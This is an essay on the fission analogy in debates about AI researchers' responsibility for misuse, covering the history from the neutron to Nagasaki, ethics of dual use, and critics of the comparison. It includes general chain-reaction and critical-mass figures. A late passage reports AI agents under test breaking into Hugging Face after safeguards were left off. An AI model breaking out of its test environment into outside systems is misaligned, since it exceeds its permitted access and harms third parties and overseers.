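# The Nuclear-Fission Analogy and the Responsibility of AI Researchers for Misuse

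## What happened between the discovery of fission and the bomb?

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones. Two chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938 while studying something else, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two fission bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The fission analogy compares research on artificial intelligence (AI) to the nuclear research of the 1930s and 1940s and draws moral conclusions about the researchers. Whether those conclusions hold depends a good deal on who did what, when, and with what knowledge, and an account that goes straight from the discovery to Hiroshima leaves out most of this.

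### Fission and the chain reaction

A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element (uranium has 92), but the number of neutrons can vary, and physicists call the variants isotopes. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238. Less than 1 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a stray neutron, it becomes unstable and usually breaks roughly in half. The two fragments together have slightly less mass than the original nucleus and neutron. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* explains that most of the missing mass becomes the energy with which the fragments fly apart.

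The splitting nucleus also releases two or three neutrons. If these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction, and the energy released multiplies. If each fission causes exactly two more, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and after 80 doublings to 2⁸⁰, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei, according to Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), which corrects an error in the wartime lecture notes where this calculation first appeared. So 80 doublings correspond to roughly half a kilogram. Ten doublings earlier, the count corresponds to about half a gram, so nearly all the energy is released in the last ten doublings.

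A neutron travels for about ten nanoseconds before it causes a fission, so 80 doublings take less than a microsecond. The complete fission of one kilogram would release as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, according to figures that *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) takes from the same lecture notes.

Neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump of uranium before they hit a nucleus, so a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity, called the critical mass, which is 52 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. The lump also heats up and expands as it reacts, and once it has expanded by about a centimetre, too many neutrons escape and the reaction stops. Reed puts the core of the Hiroshima bomb at 60 kilograms, of which about 2 percent fissioned.

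Natural uranium cannot explode, because uranium-238 slows and captures fast neutrons without splitting. Physicists found two ways around this. One was to separate out the uranium-235, which is very hard because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical. The other was to slow the neutrons with a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. This makes a reactor that produces steady heat, but it can't directly make a bomb, because a neutron takes about a microsecond to slow down and an explosion would be over by then. But inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, a new element that fissions easily and that chemists can separate from uranium. Research on a power source was therefore also research on a weapon, although nobody knew this for some time.

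### From the neutron to Nagasaki

James Chadwick identified the neutron at Cambridge in 1932. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, so the neutron was an excellent projectile for bombarding them. Few physicists expected this to yield useful energy. Ernest Rutherford, the head of the Cambridge laboratory and the leading figure in the field, told a scientific meeting in 1933 that anyone who spoke of using atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, show that the remark was based on sound physics, because the accelerators of the day consumed far more energy than their few reactions released.

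Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just reached England as a refugee, began looking for a way around the difficulty that same year. He reasoned that a reaction would sustain itself if some element gave off two particles for each one that struck it, but he had no such element. The historian Spencer Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that the mechanisms Szilard was then considering were unworkable, as senior British physicists told him.

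In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realizing it. They and others took the products for new elements heavier than uranium, and in Berlin Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann spent years trying to identify them. In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found that one of the products was barium, whose nucleus is little more than half the size of uranium's. They wrote to Meitner, who had by then fled to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus must have split in two. Frisch confirmed this by experiment in Copenhagen. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission* records that the papers that followed introduced the word "fission".

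The German paper came out on 6 January 1939, and by 26 January physicists in New York and Paris had verified the effect, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*. A chain reaction was possible only if fission released enough neutrons. Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris finished an experiment on 8 March that detected some. Two teams at Columbia University in New York, one with Fermi and one with Szilard, finished theirs a week later, on the day German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. In April the Paris team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, and the Columbia physicists published estimates of about two. (The true value is about 2.5.) That same month, scientists in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union approached their governments about uranium.

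Most physicists still doubted that a bomb was possible. War began in Europe in September 1939, and in October President Roosevelt received a letter, drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, on the military implications of uranium. Physicists took the decisive steps in the spring of 1940 but did not publish them. The American government did not commit to a large project until the autumn of 1941, after a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

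On 2 December 1942 Fermi's group, by then in Chicago, started the first reactor. In April 1943 scientists began gathering at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the weapons, and in 1944 a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began to produce uranium-235 while large reactors to make plutonium went up at Hanford, Washington. The first test, in New Mexico, took place on 16 July 1945. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki on 9 August, six years and eight months after the barium result in Berlin.

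### Was there a secret of the bomb?

Weart lists nine discoveries that together showed how to build an atomic bomb, and he calls the list partial. He offers it in answer to the common idea that the bomb's secret was a single formula that somebody could have kept hidden.

| Date | Discovery | Who made it | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Alpha particles or neutrons can make nuclei radioactive | Joliot and Irène Curie (France); Fermi (Italy) | Yes |
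| December 1938 | Neutrons can split uranium | Hahn and Strassmann (Germany); Frisch (Denmark); Meitner (Sweden) | Yes |
| March 1939 | Fission releases neutrons | Two teams at Columbia (US); Joliot's team (France) | Yes |
| March 1939 | Each fission releases two or three | The same teams | Yes |
| March 1939 | Uranium-235 is the isotope that fissions | Niels Bohr and John Wheeler (US) | Yes |
| June 1939 to February 1940 | A reactor will work, given a suitable moderator | Szilard (US); Joliot's team (France); Werner Heisenberg (Germany); several Soviet groups | No |
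| Spring 1940 | Carbon is a suitable moderator | Fermi and Herbert Anderson (US) | No |
| Spring 1940 | A reactor can make a fissionable element, plutonium | Louis Turner (US) | No |
| Spring 1940 | Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be isolated | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (UK) | No |

The dates are a little rough. The neutron counts reached print in April, and the full theory by Bohr and Wheeler only in September.

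No single result in the table was enough to build a bomb. Hahn and Strassmann showed that uranium splits, but not whether anything follows from the split. The neutron counts made a chain reaction plausible in ordinary uranium, which cannot explode. Turner assumed a reactor that no one had yet built, and Frisch and Peierls assumed a method of separating isotopes on an industrial scale.

The rows also do not form a single sequence. The Hiroshima bomb used separated uranium-235 and did not depend on the carbon measurement or on Turner's idea, while the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium made in reactors moderated with graphite, a form of carbon. If either route had failed, the other would still have led to a weapon. Both bombs relied on fission and the neutrons it releases, so those two results were necessary. The claim that there was no single secret is right in the sense that no one result was sufficient.

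The list ends five years before Hiroshima. In those years the United States built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which according to Reed employed hundreds of thousands of people and cost close to two billion dollars at 1945 prices. Researchers also had to learn new physics. In the summer of 1944 the staff at Los Alamos learned that plutonium from a reactor gives off so many stray neutrons that the simplest design, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another, would go off too early and fizzle. The nine discoveries on the list did not reveal this problem. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised several of its research groups to find a faster way of assembling the core.

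### Four kinds of contributor

The people who contributed can be divided into four groups by what they did. Hahn, Strassmann, Meitner and Frisch discovered and explained fission. A larger group showed that a chain reaction was feasible. The Paris and Columbia teams did this by counting neutrons, and Turner, Frisch and Peierls then identified the two routes to an explosive. The weapon builders designed and manufactured the bombs at Los Alamos and in the plants that supplied it. President Truman and the officials and officers around him made the decisions about using them.

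One person could fill several of these roles. Frisch helped to explain fission at Christmas 1938, calculated in 1940 that a uranium bomb was possible, and later worked at Los Alamos. Fermi split uranium without realizing it, counted the neutrons it released, built the first reactor, and then also joined Los Alamos. An argument that excuses Frisch's work in 1938 may not excuse his work in 1940, when he knew he was writing about a bomb. The roles also differ in how many other people's decisions came between the work and the deaths at Hiroshima, with very many for Hahn and hardly any for Truman.

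### Dual use and responsibility

Fission is a standard example of dual use. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces two senses of the term through the literature. In arms control, it describes technology with both civilian and military applications. In ethics, it describes knowledge or technology that can serve both good and seriously harmful ends. The two distinctions don't always match, since a military use may be defensible, for instance in deterring an attack, and a civilian use may be vicious. The ethical sense is the relevant one for judging researchers.

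Calling research dual-use settles little, because much useful knowledge can also be used to do harm. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) defines a narrower "dual-use problem". Someone faces it when a project is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, when people could use that knowledge well or badly, and when the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. Creating knowledge and spreading it are separate choices under this definition, so Fermi arguably faced two such problems in March 1939, whether to look for the neutrons and whether to publish what he found. Journal editors and governments can face dual-use problems too.

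Dual-use AI research produces results that can be used for good or for serious harm. For example, a method that lets an AI model find software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. The research often produces model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a working AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of heavy spring rain that is responsible for a rich growth of plants, though nobody thinks of praising the rain. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome. Hahn and Strassmann have some causal responsibility for Hiroshima because the bomb depended on the discovery of fission, and so does Chadwick, who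 discovered the neutron. Whether any of them deserves blame also depends on things such as what they could have known.

In everyday speech, "moral responsibility" can also mean an obligation, as in the claim that a rich country has a moral responsibility to help a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this use from the question of blame, and it helps to do the same when arguing about researchers. Calling AI researchers responsible for misuse may mean that they will deserve blame if it happens, or that they ought to take precautions now. Someone can accept that researchers have a duty to take precautions and still doubt that those who did so would be to blame for another person's actions.

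## Who compares AI research with fission research, and what do they argue from it?

People who compare AI research with fission research include the head of an AI company, a film director, a US senator, a venture capitalist and several dozen academics. Some use the comparison to argue for early precautions, some to argue that their own side should build the technology before a rival does, and some to argue that nobody will stop AI, just as nobody could have stopped the bomb.

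### Rhodes's book and the "Oppenheimer moment"

Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a 900-page history that won a Pulitzer Prize, has become essential reading at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Cory Weinberg of The Information, who visited Rhodes in 2026, reports that the company's employee book club ordered 100 copies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts it among his favourite books and has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard. In July 2023 the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews told the radio programme Marketplace that histories of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, had already become required reading among some AI researchers. That spring the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had interviewed Rhodes for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, which listed the similarities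 between the project and AI progress as its first topic.

Rhodes is much less alarmed than his readers. He spoke to the Anthropic book club in late 2025, and he told Weinberg that he is struck by the "moral panic" over AI, which he thinks accompanies every new technology. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the devil's excrement, and the first cars drew protests too. In his view, people gradually place legal and moral controls on a technology until it becomes an ordinary part of life. Amodei, by contrast, puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" for civilization at 25 percent. Rhodes's example shows that someone can know the history of the bomb thoroughly and still not think AI is like it. The pattern he describes doesn't fit the bomb very well, though, because atomic bombs destroyed two cities before anyone had agreed on any controls.

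Christopher Nolan, who directed the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, gave the comparison its best-known phrase. At a July 2023 panel discussion attended by Syfy Wire, he said that leading AI researchers "literally" called the present their "Oppenheimer moment" and were looking to the physicist's story to learn what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* also reports his remark that people who innovate with technology have to maintain accountability. Journalists were still repeating the phrase three years later (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*). Nolan's account of the researchers' views is second-hand, and he was promoting a film. It is decent evidence that some researchers were asking what their responsibilities were,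 but it doesn't show how they answered.

### Five conclusions from the same history

The most useful way to group these arguments is by their conclusions. Some conclude that AI researchers should foresee misuse and take precautions, and others that they should withhold their results. Others conclude that researchers should build the technology before a rival does, accept that discovery cannot be stopped, or speak out and organise.

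**Foresee and take precautions.** In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* (2023), US senator Edward Markey argues that Congress should heed the warnings about AI and regulate the companies. He points out that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's postwar call for international control of nuclear technology, and an arms race followed. He also gives a clear example of dual use, in which researchers asked an AI model to design chemical weapons and it produced 40,000 candidates in six hours. But Markey places the duty to act on legislators, and Oppenheimer appears only as a man who gave his warning after the bomb had been built.

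The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) argues from the Manhattan Project that AI researchers must do safety work early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) summarizes his reasoning. Soviet spies got key ideas out of the project despite its security, so an AI laboratory with equally good security should expect its rivals to stay close behind. With rivals that close, a laboratory that postpones its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system will have almost no time to do any.

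The argument for withholding results takes Szilard as its model, because he tried to persuade other physicists to keep fission research secret. According to Hatz, Katja Grace (2015) credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best, although his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) go further and argue that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

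In Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses Rhodes's book and distinguishes hiding the bomb project's existence from hiding its technical details. Hiding its existence achieved little, since foreign physicists noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing. Hiding the details mattered more, because the information spies gave the Soviet Union, including how to assemble a plutonium core by implosion, saved it about two years by Rhodes's estimate. If that is right, a researcher who wants to withhold something should probably withhold the method rather than the general idea.

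Some use the comparison to argue for building advanced AI before a rival does. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area. The historical model is the Einstein letter of 1939. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, a Forbes essay by Michael Posner, says that the letter encouraged the development of nuclear weapons before Germany could build them, and that it precipitated the Manhattan Project. This compresses the history considerably, since the letter asked for contact between the government and the physicists, money for experiments and a supply of uranium, and the large project came only two years later. A writer at Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, calls it historically ignorant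 and politically reckless to use the Manhattan Project as a model for AI.

Erik Torenberg's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) starts the analogy after the bomb has been built. Torenberg works for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and was writing about a dispute in which Anthropic resisted giving the US government unrestricted military use of its models. He asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945. A private company, run by Oppenheimer from Los Alamos, owns the bomb and has two ready, but will not let the government use them on Japanese cities. It offers a public demonstration in an uninhabited place, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre, while keeping an unrestricted arsenal of its own.

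Torenberg grants that the right answer is not obvious, but he thinks anyone who would leave such power with the company bears the burden of proof. He says the choice is now whom to trust with such weapons, not whether to build them. That follows only if AI is a weapon of this kind, a premise he takes from Amodei without defending it. The company's conditions are also less absurd than he makes them sound, since some Manhattan Project scientists, who worked for the government, proposed a demonstration of the bomb in 1945.

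**Accept that discovery cannot be stopped.** Barak was struck by how many physicists, in six countries, saw the possibility of a bomb once Hahn and Strassmann had published. "It truly was inevitable," he writes. He adds an economic argument. Most of the Manhattan Project's enormous cost came from the rush to finish during the war, and other countries later built bombs for much less. A new technology thus gets cheaper over time until someone is bound to build it. Barak expects the same of AI, and he infers that a pause would make little long-term difference and might let several countries or companies arrive together. (Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, offered a personal version in 2023 when he consoled himself that somebody else would have done his work.)

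Barak also gives a reason not to conclude too much from this. He estimates that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later. By then the war with Japan would have been over, and nobody would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. So even if an invention is inevitable, people can still affect when it arrives, and the timing may affect who dies. Barak also thinks people have a lot of choice in how an invention is used. He points out that it was not inevitable that the world would hold thousands of thermonuclear missiles, or that no country would use one in war after 1945.

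One argument drawn from the comparison is that AI researchers should speak out and organise. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (December 2026) argues from the fission scientists' example that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. Posner takes almost the opposite view of the fission scientists, holding that they understood the dangers better than anyone but felt powerless to limit them. He sees AI scientists now raising alarms as they did.

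An AI researcher can reach a large audience, but views on social media don't confer the authority to set limits, which Posner's physicists also lacked. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post had more than 110 million views and drew far more attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him.

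### How the argument works, and why the choice of physicist matters

Behind all five uses is roughly the same argument:

1. A certain physicist, in a certain year, acted rightly or wrongly.
2. AI researchers today resemble that physicist in the respects that made the action right or wrong.
3. So AI researchers who act in the same way are also acting rightly or wrongly.

Hatz found that writers who defend the comparison usually mention that both technologies are transformative and dual-use, began with scientific breakthroughs, matter strategically, and could do harm on a global scale. These similarities between the technologies suggest that the stakes are high in both cases. A verdict on a person also depends on things such as what they knew, what else they could have done, and what would have happened if they had done it. Two people who work on equally dangerous technologies can deserve quite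 different judgements if one had been told of the danger and the other had no way of knowing.

The first step also matters more than it seems to, because much depends on which physicist one picks and when. Szilard alone can be used to support three of the five conclusions. Early in 1939 he urged his colleagues not to publish their neutron results, which makes him a model for withholding research. By that summer he was drafting the letter to Roosevelt, so people who want to build first can also cite him. In July 1945 he circulated a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first publishing terms and giving it a chance to surrender, which makes him a model for speaking out. Amodei says that he identifies with Szilard, but we can infer little from this about what he thinks an AI company should do unless we know which of these actions he has in mind.

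I think Szilard can fairly be read as consistent. He wanted to keep the bomb out of the wrong hands throughout, and he changed his methods as Germany's prospects and America's changed. AI researchers would then have to copy his principle rather than his methods. To apply it, they would need to know whether their own situation is more like early 1939, the summer of 1939 or 1945, which they can't learn from the comparison.

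### What the academic literature compares

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that mainly aimed to give insights into AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

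She sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

| Problem area | Nuclear material the works draw on |
|---|---|
| Early development and governance of a transformative technology | The years from the discovery of fission to the first failed plans for international control |
| International security risks and strategy | Arms races, deterrence, restrictions on the spread of weapons |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency, arms control treaties, verification |
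| Domestic safety regulation | Safety rules for nuclear power, liability law, incident reporting |

Only the first area has much to do with individual scientists, partly because of how the review selected works. An essay on whether Oppenheimer should have refused would not have qualified if it made no policy recommendation. The review is therefore a good guide to how governance scholars use nuclear history, but a weaker guide to the moral argument about researchers, much of which appears in magazines, blogs and interviews.

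Hatz also finds a shift over time. Early studies, such as Grace's, often examined the discovery of fission and the uncertain attempts at control in the 1940s. More recent ones tend to treat AI as a strategic technology that already exists, and compare it with later stages of nuclear history, when there were reactors to inspect and treaties to negotiate. But some early works dealt with military strategy, and some recent ones return to the 1940s. Hatz suggests that the rapid development of AI caused the shift, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can publish.

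The change affects what researchers are responsible for. A physicist in 1939 had to decide whether to run an experiment and whether to publish it. The operator of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe, and one proposal in the review would similarly require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. If AI in 2026 is more like an operating industry than a new discovery, then much of the responsibility consists of demonstrating safety, and it falls on companies as well as their employees.

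### Does the comparison flatter the AI industry?

Some critics think the comparison helps AI companies. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, while Hatz defends them as useful even where the two cases differ. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate about AI's dangers by cultivating "the myth of super-smart men" whose creations are beyond the rest of us. This implies that AI is so dangerous because it is the product of their genius. The industry also presents technical progress as something like a law of nature, which makes it seem pointless to object.

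Ball objects to talk of extinction in general, but the objection easily extends to the fission analogy. A researcher who compares himself to Oppenheimer may sound remorseful, but he is also claiming to have made something as momentous as the atomic bomb. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) suggests that alarm can serve as marketing and draw attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other existing harms. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, likewise calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack.

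The charge of flattery has three weaknesses. Ball concedes that many people who raise the alarm, including Coxon and Hubinger, seem sincere. Several of those who press the nuclear comparison hardest, such as Markey and the writers at Common Dreams, are critics of the industry with nothing to sell. An argument can also be sound even if the person making it enjoys doing so.

The charge of exaggeration depends on what AI can do, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. In 2026, Timnit Gebru and Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' approaching?") that the mathematical results AI companies were showing off were less novel than they appeared. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Ball (2026), in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, called it "truly a milestone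 event". The proof makes it hard to argue that the companies are merely overselling a mediocre product. However, great ability in mathematics doesn't establish that AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

The best reply to Ball is that the moral argument doesn't need anything on that scale, because much smaller harms can give a researcher a dual-use problem in Douglas's sense. Ball himself discusses one such case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many reports said a model had "gone rogue". To play down the story, Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. But if Mitchell is right, people created a risk they should have noticed, which is negligence, and one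 can hold them responsible without believing that AI will end the world.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Ball, Gebru and Bender complain that talk of rogue models shifts responsibility from companies to their products, and a story about one tormented physicist can also draw attention away from a company's responsibility. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes this point with an explicit nuclear comparison, describing AI as a world of vast private fortunes and risky debt rather than "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. AI researchers with scruples about their work face financial pressures of a kind that Oppenheimer did not.

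Tooze thinks the comparison is too comforting, because people know how the nuclear arms race turned out. When they compare AI to it, they tacitly assume that somebody will manage the danger this time too.

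## Could the researchers have foreseen the harm?

To judge the physicists fairly, we have to go by what each of them knew, or should have known, at the time. This is hard in hindsight, because once we know that the bomb was built by 1945, it looks like the obvious result of fission.

### Recklessness and negligence

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) gives a standard for judging this. She argues that people are responsible for what they intend and, to some extent, for the side effects of what they do. For side effects, she borrows two kinds of fault from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, while someone who creates such a risk without noticing it, but should have noticed, is negligent. Her example is a landowner who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer. If the fire spreads,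 a landowner who never thought about that risk was negligent, and one who thought about it and decided not to care was reckless.

Recklessness and negligence both require the risk to be unreasonable. A driver who speeds through a city with a badly injured passenger knowingly endangers other people but isn't reckless, because the risk is reasonable. So foreseeing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientist to be at fault for it.

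To decide what someone should have foreseen, courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because researchers in a field know each other and constantly discuss what their results might lead to. Historians can often find out what they said.

Some scientists have denied that they have any such duty. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that society needs knowledge so badly that it should leave scientists free of other obligations. Douglas compares this with the position of a defence lawyer, who need not report a client's past crimes. That exemption works only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Nobody has the equivalent job in science, and anyone who took it on would need a say in every laboratory decision, which would destroy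 the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. She also points out that we don't treat knowledge as overriding everything else, since we don't let scientists test chemicals on children. She concludes that most research should go ahead, though scientists may have to do it differently.

### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark survives in more than one version. The one that Badash and colleagues quote applies only to the means and knowledge of the day, and it was true. A footnote to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes another version, from a biography of Rutherford, in which he also wrongly doubted that physicists would ever control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent.

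Rutherford may have been less certain in private. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues can't tell whether this was intuition or idle chatter. In 1936 Rutherford said that even the most imaginative scientist could rarely foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery, and he proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to look for harmful applications. Douglas's argument implies that such a committee could help but would always lag behind the research.

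It is hard to call Rutherford negligent in 1933. People had speculated about atomic explosives for thirty years, but nobody had identified a mechanism. Szilard thought of one in outline, a neutron chain reaction, after reading a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. He recalled that the idea came to him as he crossed Southampton Row in London. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he recognized the danger almost immediately. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty, because only the government could keep a patent secret. Szilard foresaw the harm about as early as anyone could have, and he took a precaution that required little of him.

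The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this episode in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933, and Szilard had his idea within about a day. Russell infers that an expert's confidence that a technology is far off gives little protection, since one new idea can remove the obstacle. He therefore argues that AI researchers should work out how to control machines more capable than people before anyone knows how to build them.

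Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but spent years failing to find an element that would sustain one. He first considered beryllium, which seemed suitable only because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. He later tried indium, which also failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. Only days earlier, Hahn and Strassmann in Berlin had found barium in uranium bombarded with neutrons, which turned out to be evidence of fission. In January Szilard cabled London to cancel his letter. He had known since 1933 what kind of reaction to look for, but other people discovered it without planning to.

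Russell's example is also a selected one, because Rutherford's dismissal is famous for turning out to be wrong. Many confident promises about the atom came to nothing. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether bicycles would soon carry radium lamps, and in 1932 a newspaper greeted the splitting of lithium as the end of "irksome manual labour". Still, Russell needs to claim only that expert assurances are unreliable, not that they are usually false. Szilard strengthens that claim because he had the idea but gave up on it in December 1938, no more able than the sceptic Rutherford to tell when the obstacle would go.

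### What Hahn could have known

Of the scientists involved, Otto Hahn has the strongest claim that he could not have foreseen the harm. Physicists had predicted the neutrino and the Higgs boson long before they detected them, but Pearson (2015) writes in *On the belated discovery of fission* that fission was "totally unexpected". In their first paper, Hahn and Strassmann called their conclusion a drastic step that went against all previous experience in nuclear physics, and allowed that a series of coincidences might have misled them. Researchers can't be blamed for failing to foresee the uses of an effect that nobody thinks is possible.

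Hahn did know that atoms contain enormous energy, which was common knowledge by then. The chemist Frederick Soddy had called the earth a storehouse of explosives in 1903, and in 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had written that scientists must consider themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. But researchers are negligent only if the danger is specific enough for a reasonable person to act on it, and these warnings were too general. A warning that some unknown discovery may one day release the energy of the atom gives a chemist in Berlin no reason to do anything differently on a particular day. If such warnings were enough, every nuclear physicist since 1903 would have been negligent, including those who used radium to treat cancer.

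The danger soon became specific. Meitner and Frisch worked out that each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few for a chemical reaction. Even they did not think of a chain reaction. Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested it to Frisch, who replied in effect that if it were possible, natural deposits of uranium would not exist. By June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, who worked at Hahn's own institute, had published an article explaining that a large enough mass of uranium might release its energy in an exceedingly violent explosion. Hahn felt guilty about Hiroshima, but his ignorance excuses the discovery in December 1938, and probably the paper of January 1939. It would not have excused similar work that summer.

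### Fermi's 10 percent

Early in 1939 Szilard and Fermi disagreed about how to treat a danger that both of them could see. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about any neutrons released in fission, because they might lead to a bomb. He asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi this, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission emitted neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and compared it with a doctor telling him he had that chance of dying from pneumonia.

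The story has become popular with people who worry about AI. It appears, for instance, in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against building superhuman AI. But the figure of 10 percent seems to come from Szilard alone. He told the story on tape around 1960, some twenty years after the event, when Fermi was already dead. There is much better evidence for the disagreement itself than for the exact number, since Szilard wrote to Joliot about secrecy on 2 February 1939.

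The campaigners' retelling also changes what Fermi was asked. In it, Rabi asks him whether chain reactions are "the real deal", and Fermi replies "Nuts!" In Szilard's account, Rabi was passing on a request for secrecy, so Fermi may have been rejecting the secrecy as much as the physics. The 10 percent was the chance of a chain reaction, which was much more likely than a bomb.

Fermi's estimate of 10 percent was reasonable as physics. Szilard thought the emission of neutrons almost certain, because the two fragments of a uranium nucleus start out with more neutrons than nuclei of their size can hold. But a chain reaction required more than emission. Fermi later explained that the exact number mattered, since a slightly higher or lower probability could decide whether a chain reaction was possible. The emission itself was easy to test. Once Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium,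 he and Walter Zinn needed a single afternoon in March to see the neutrons.

Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They were answering different questions, one about what to believe and the other about what to do. A scientist is right to resist a dramatic claim until there is evidence for it, but people have to choose precautions before the evidence is complete, and a small chance of something terrible may be enough to justify them. Someone can consistently put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent and still prepare for it. Fermi's mistake, if he made one, was to use a good rule for forming beliefs to decide what precautions to take.

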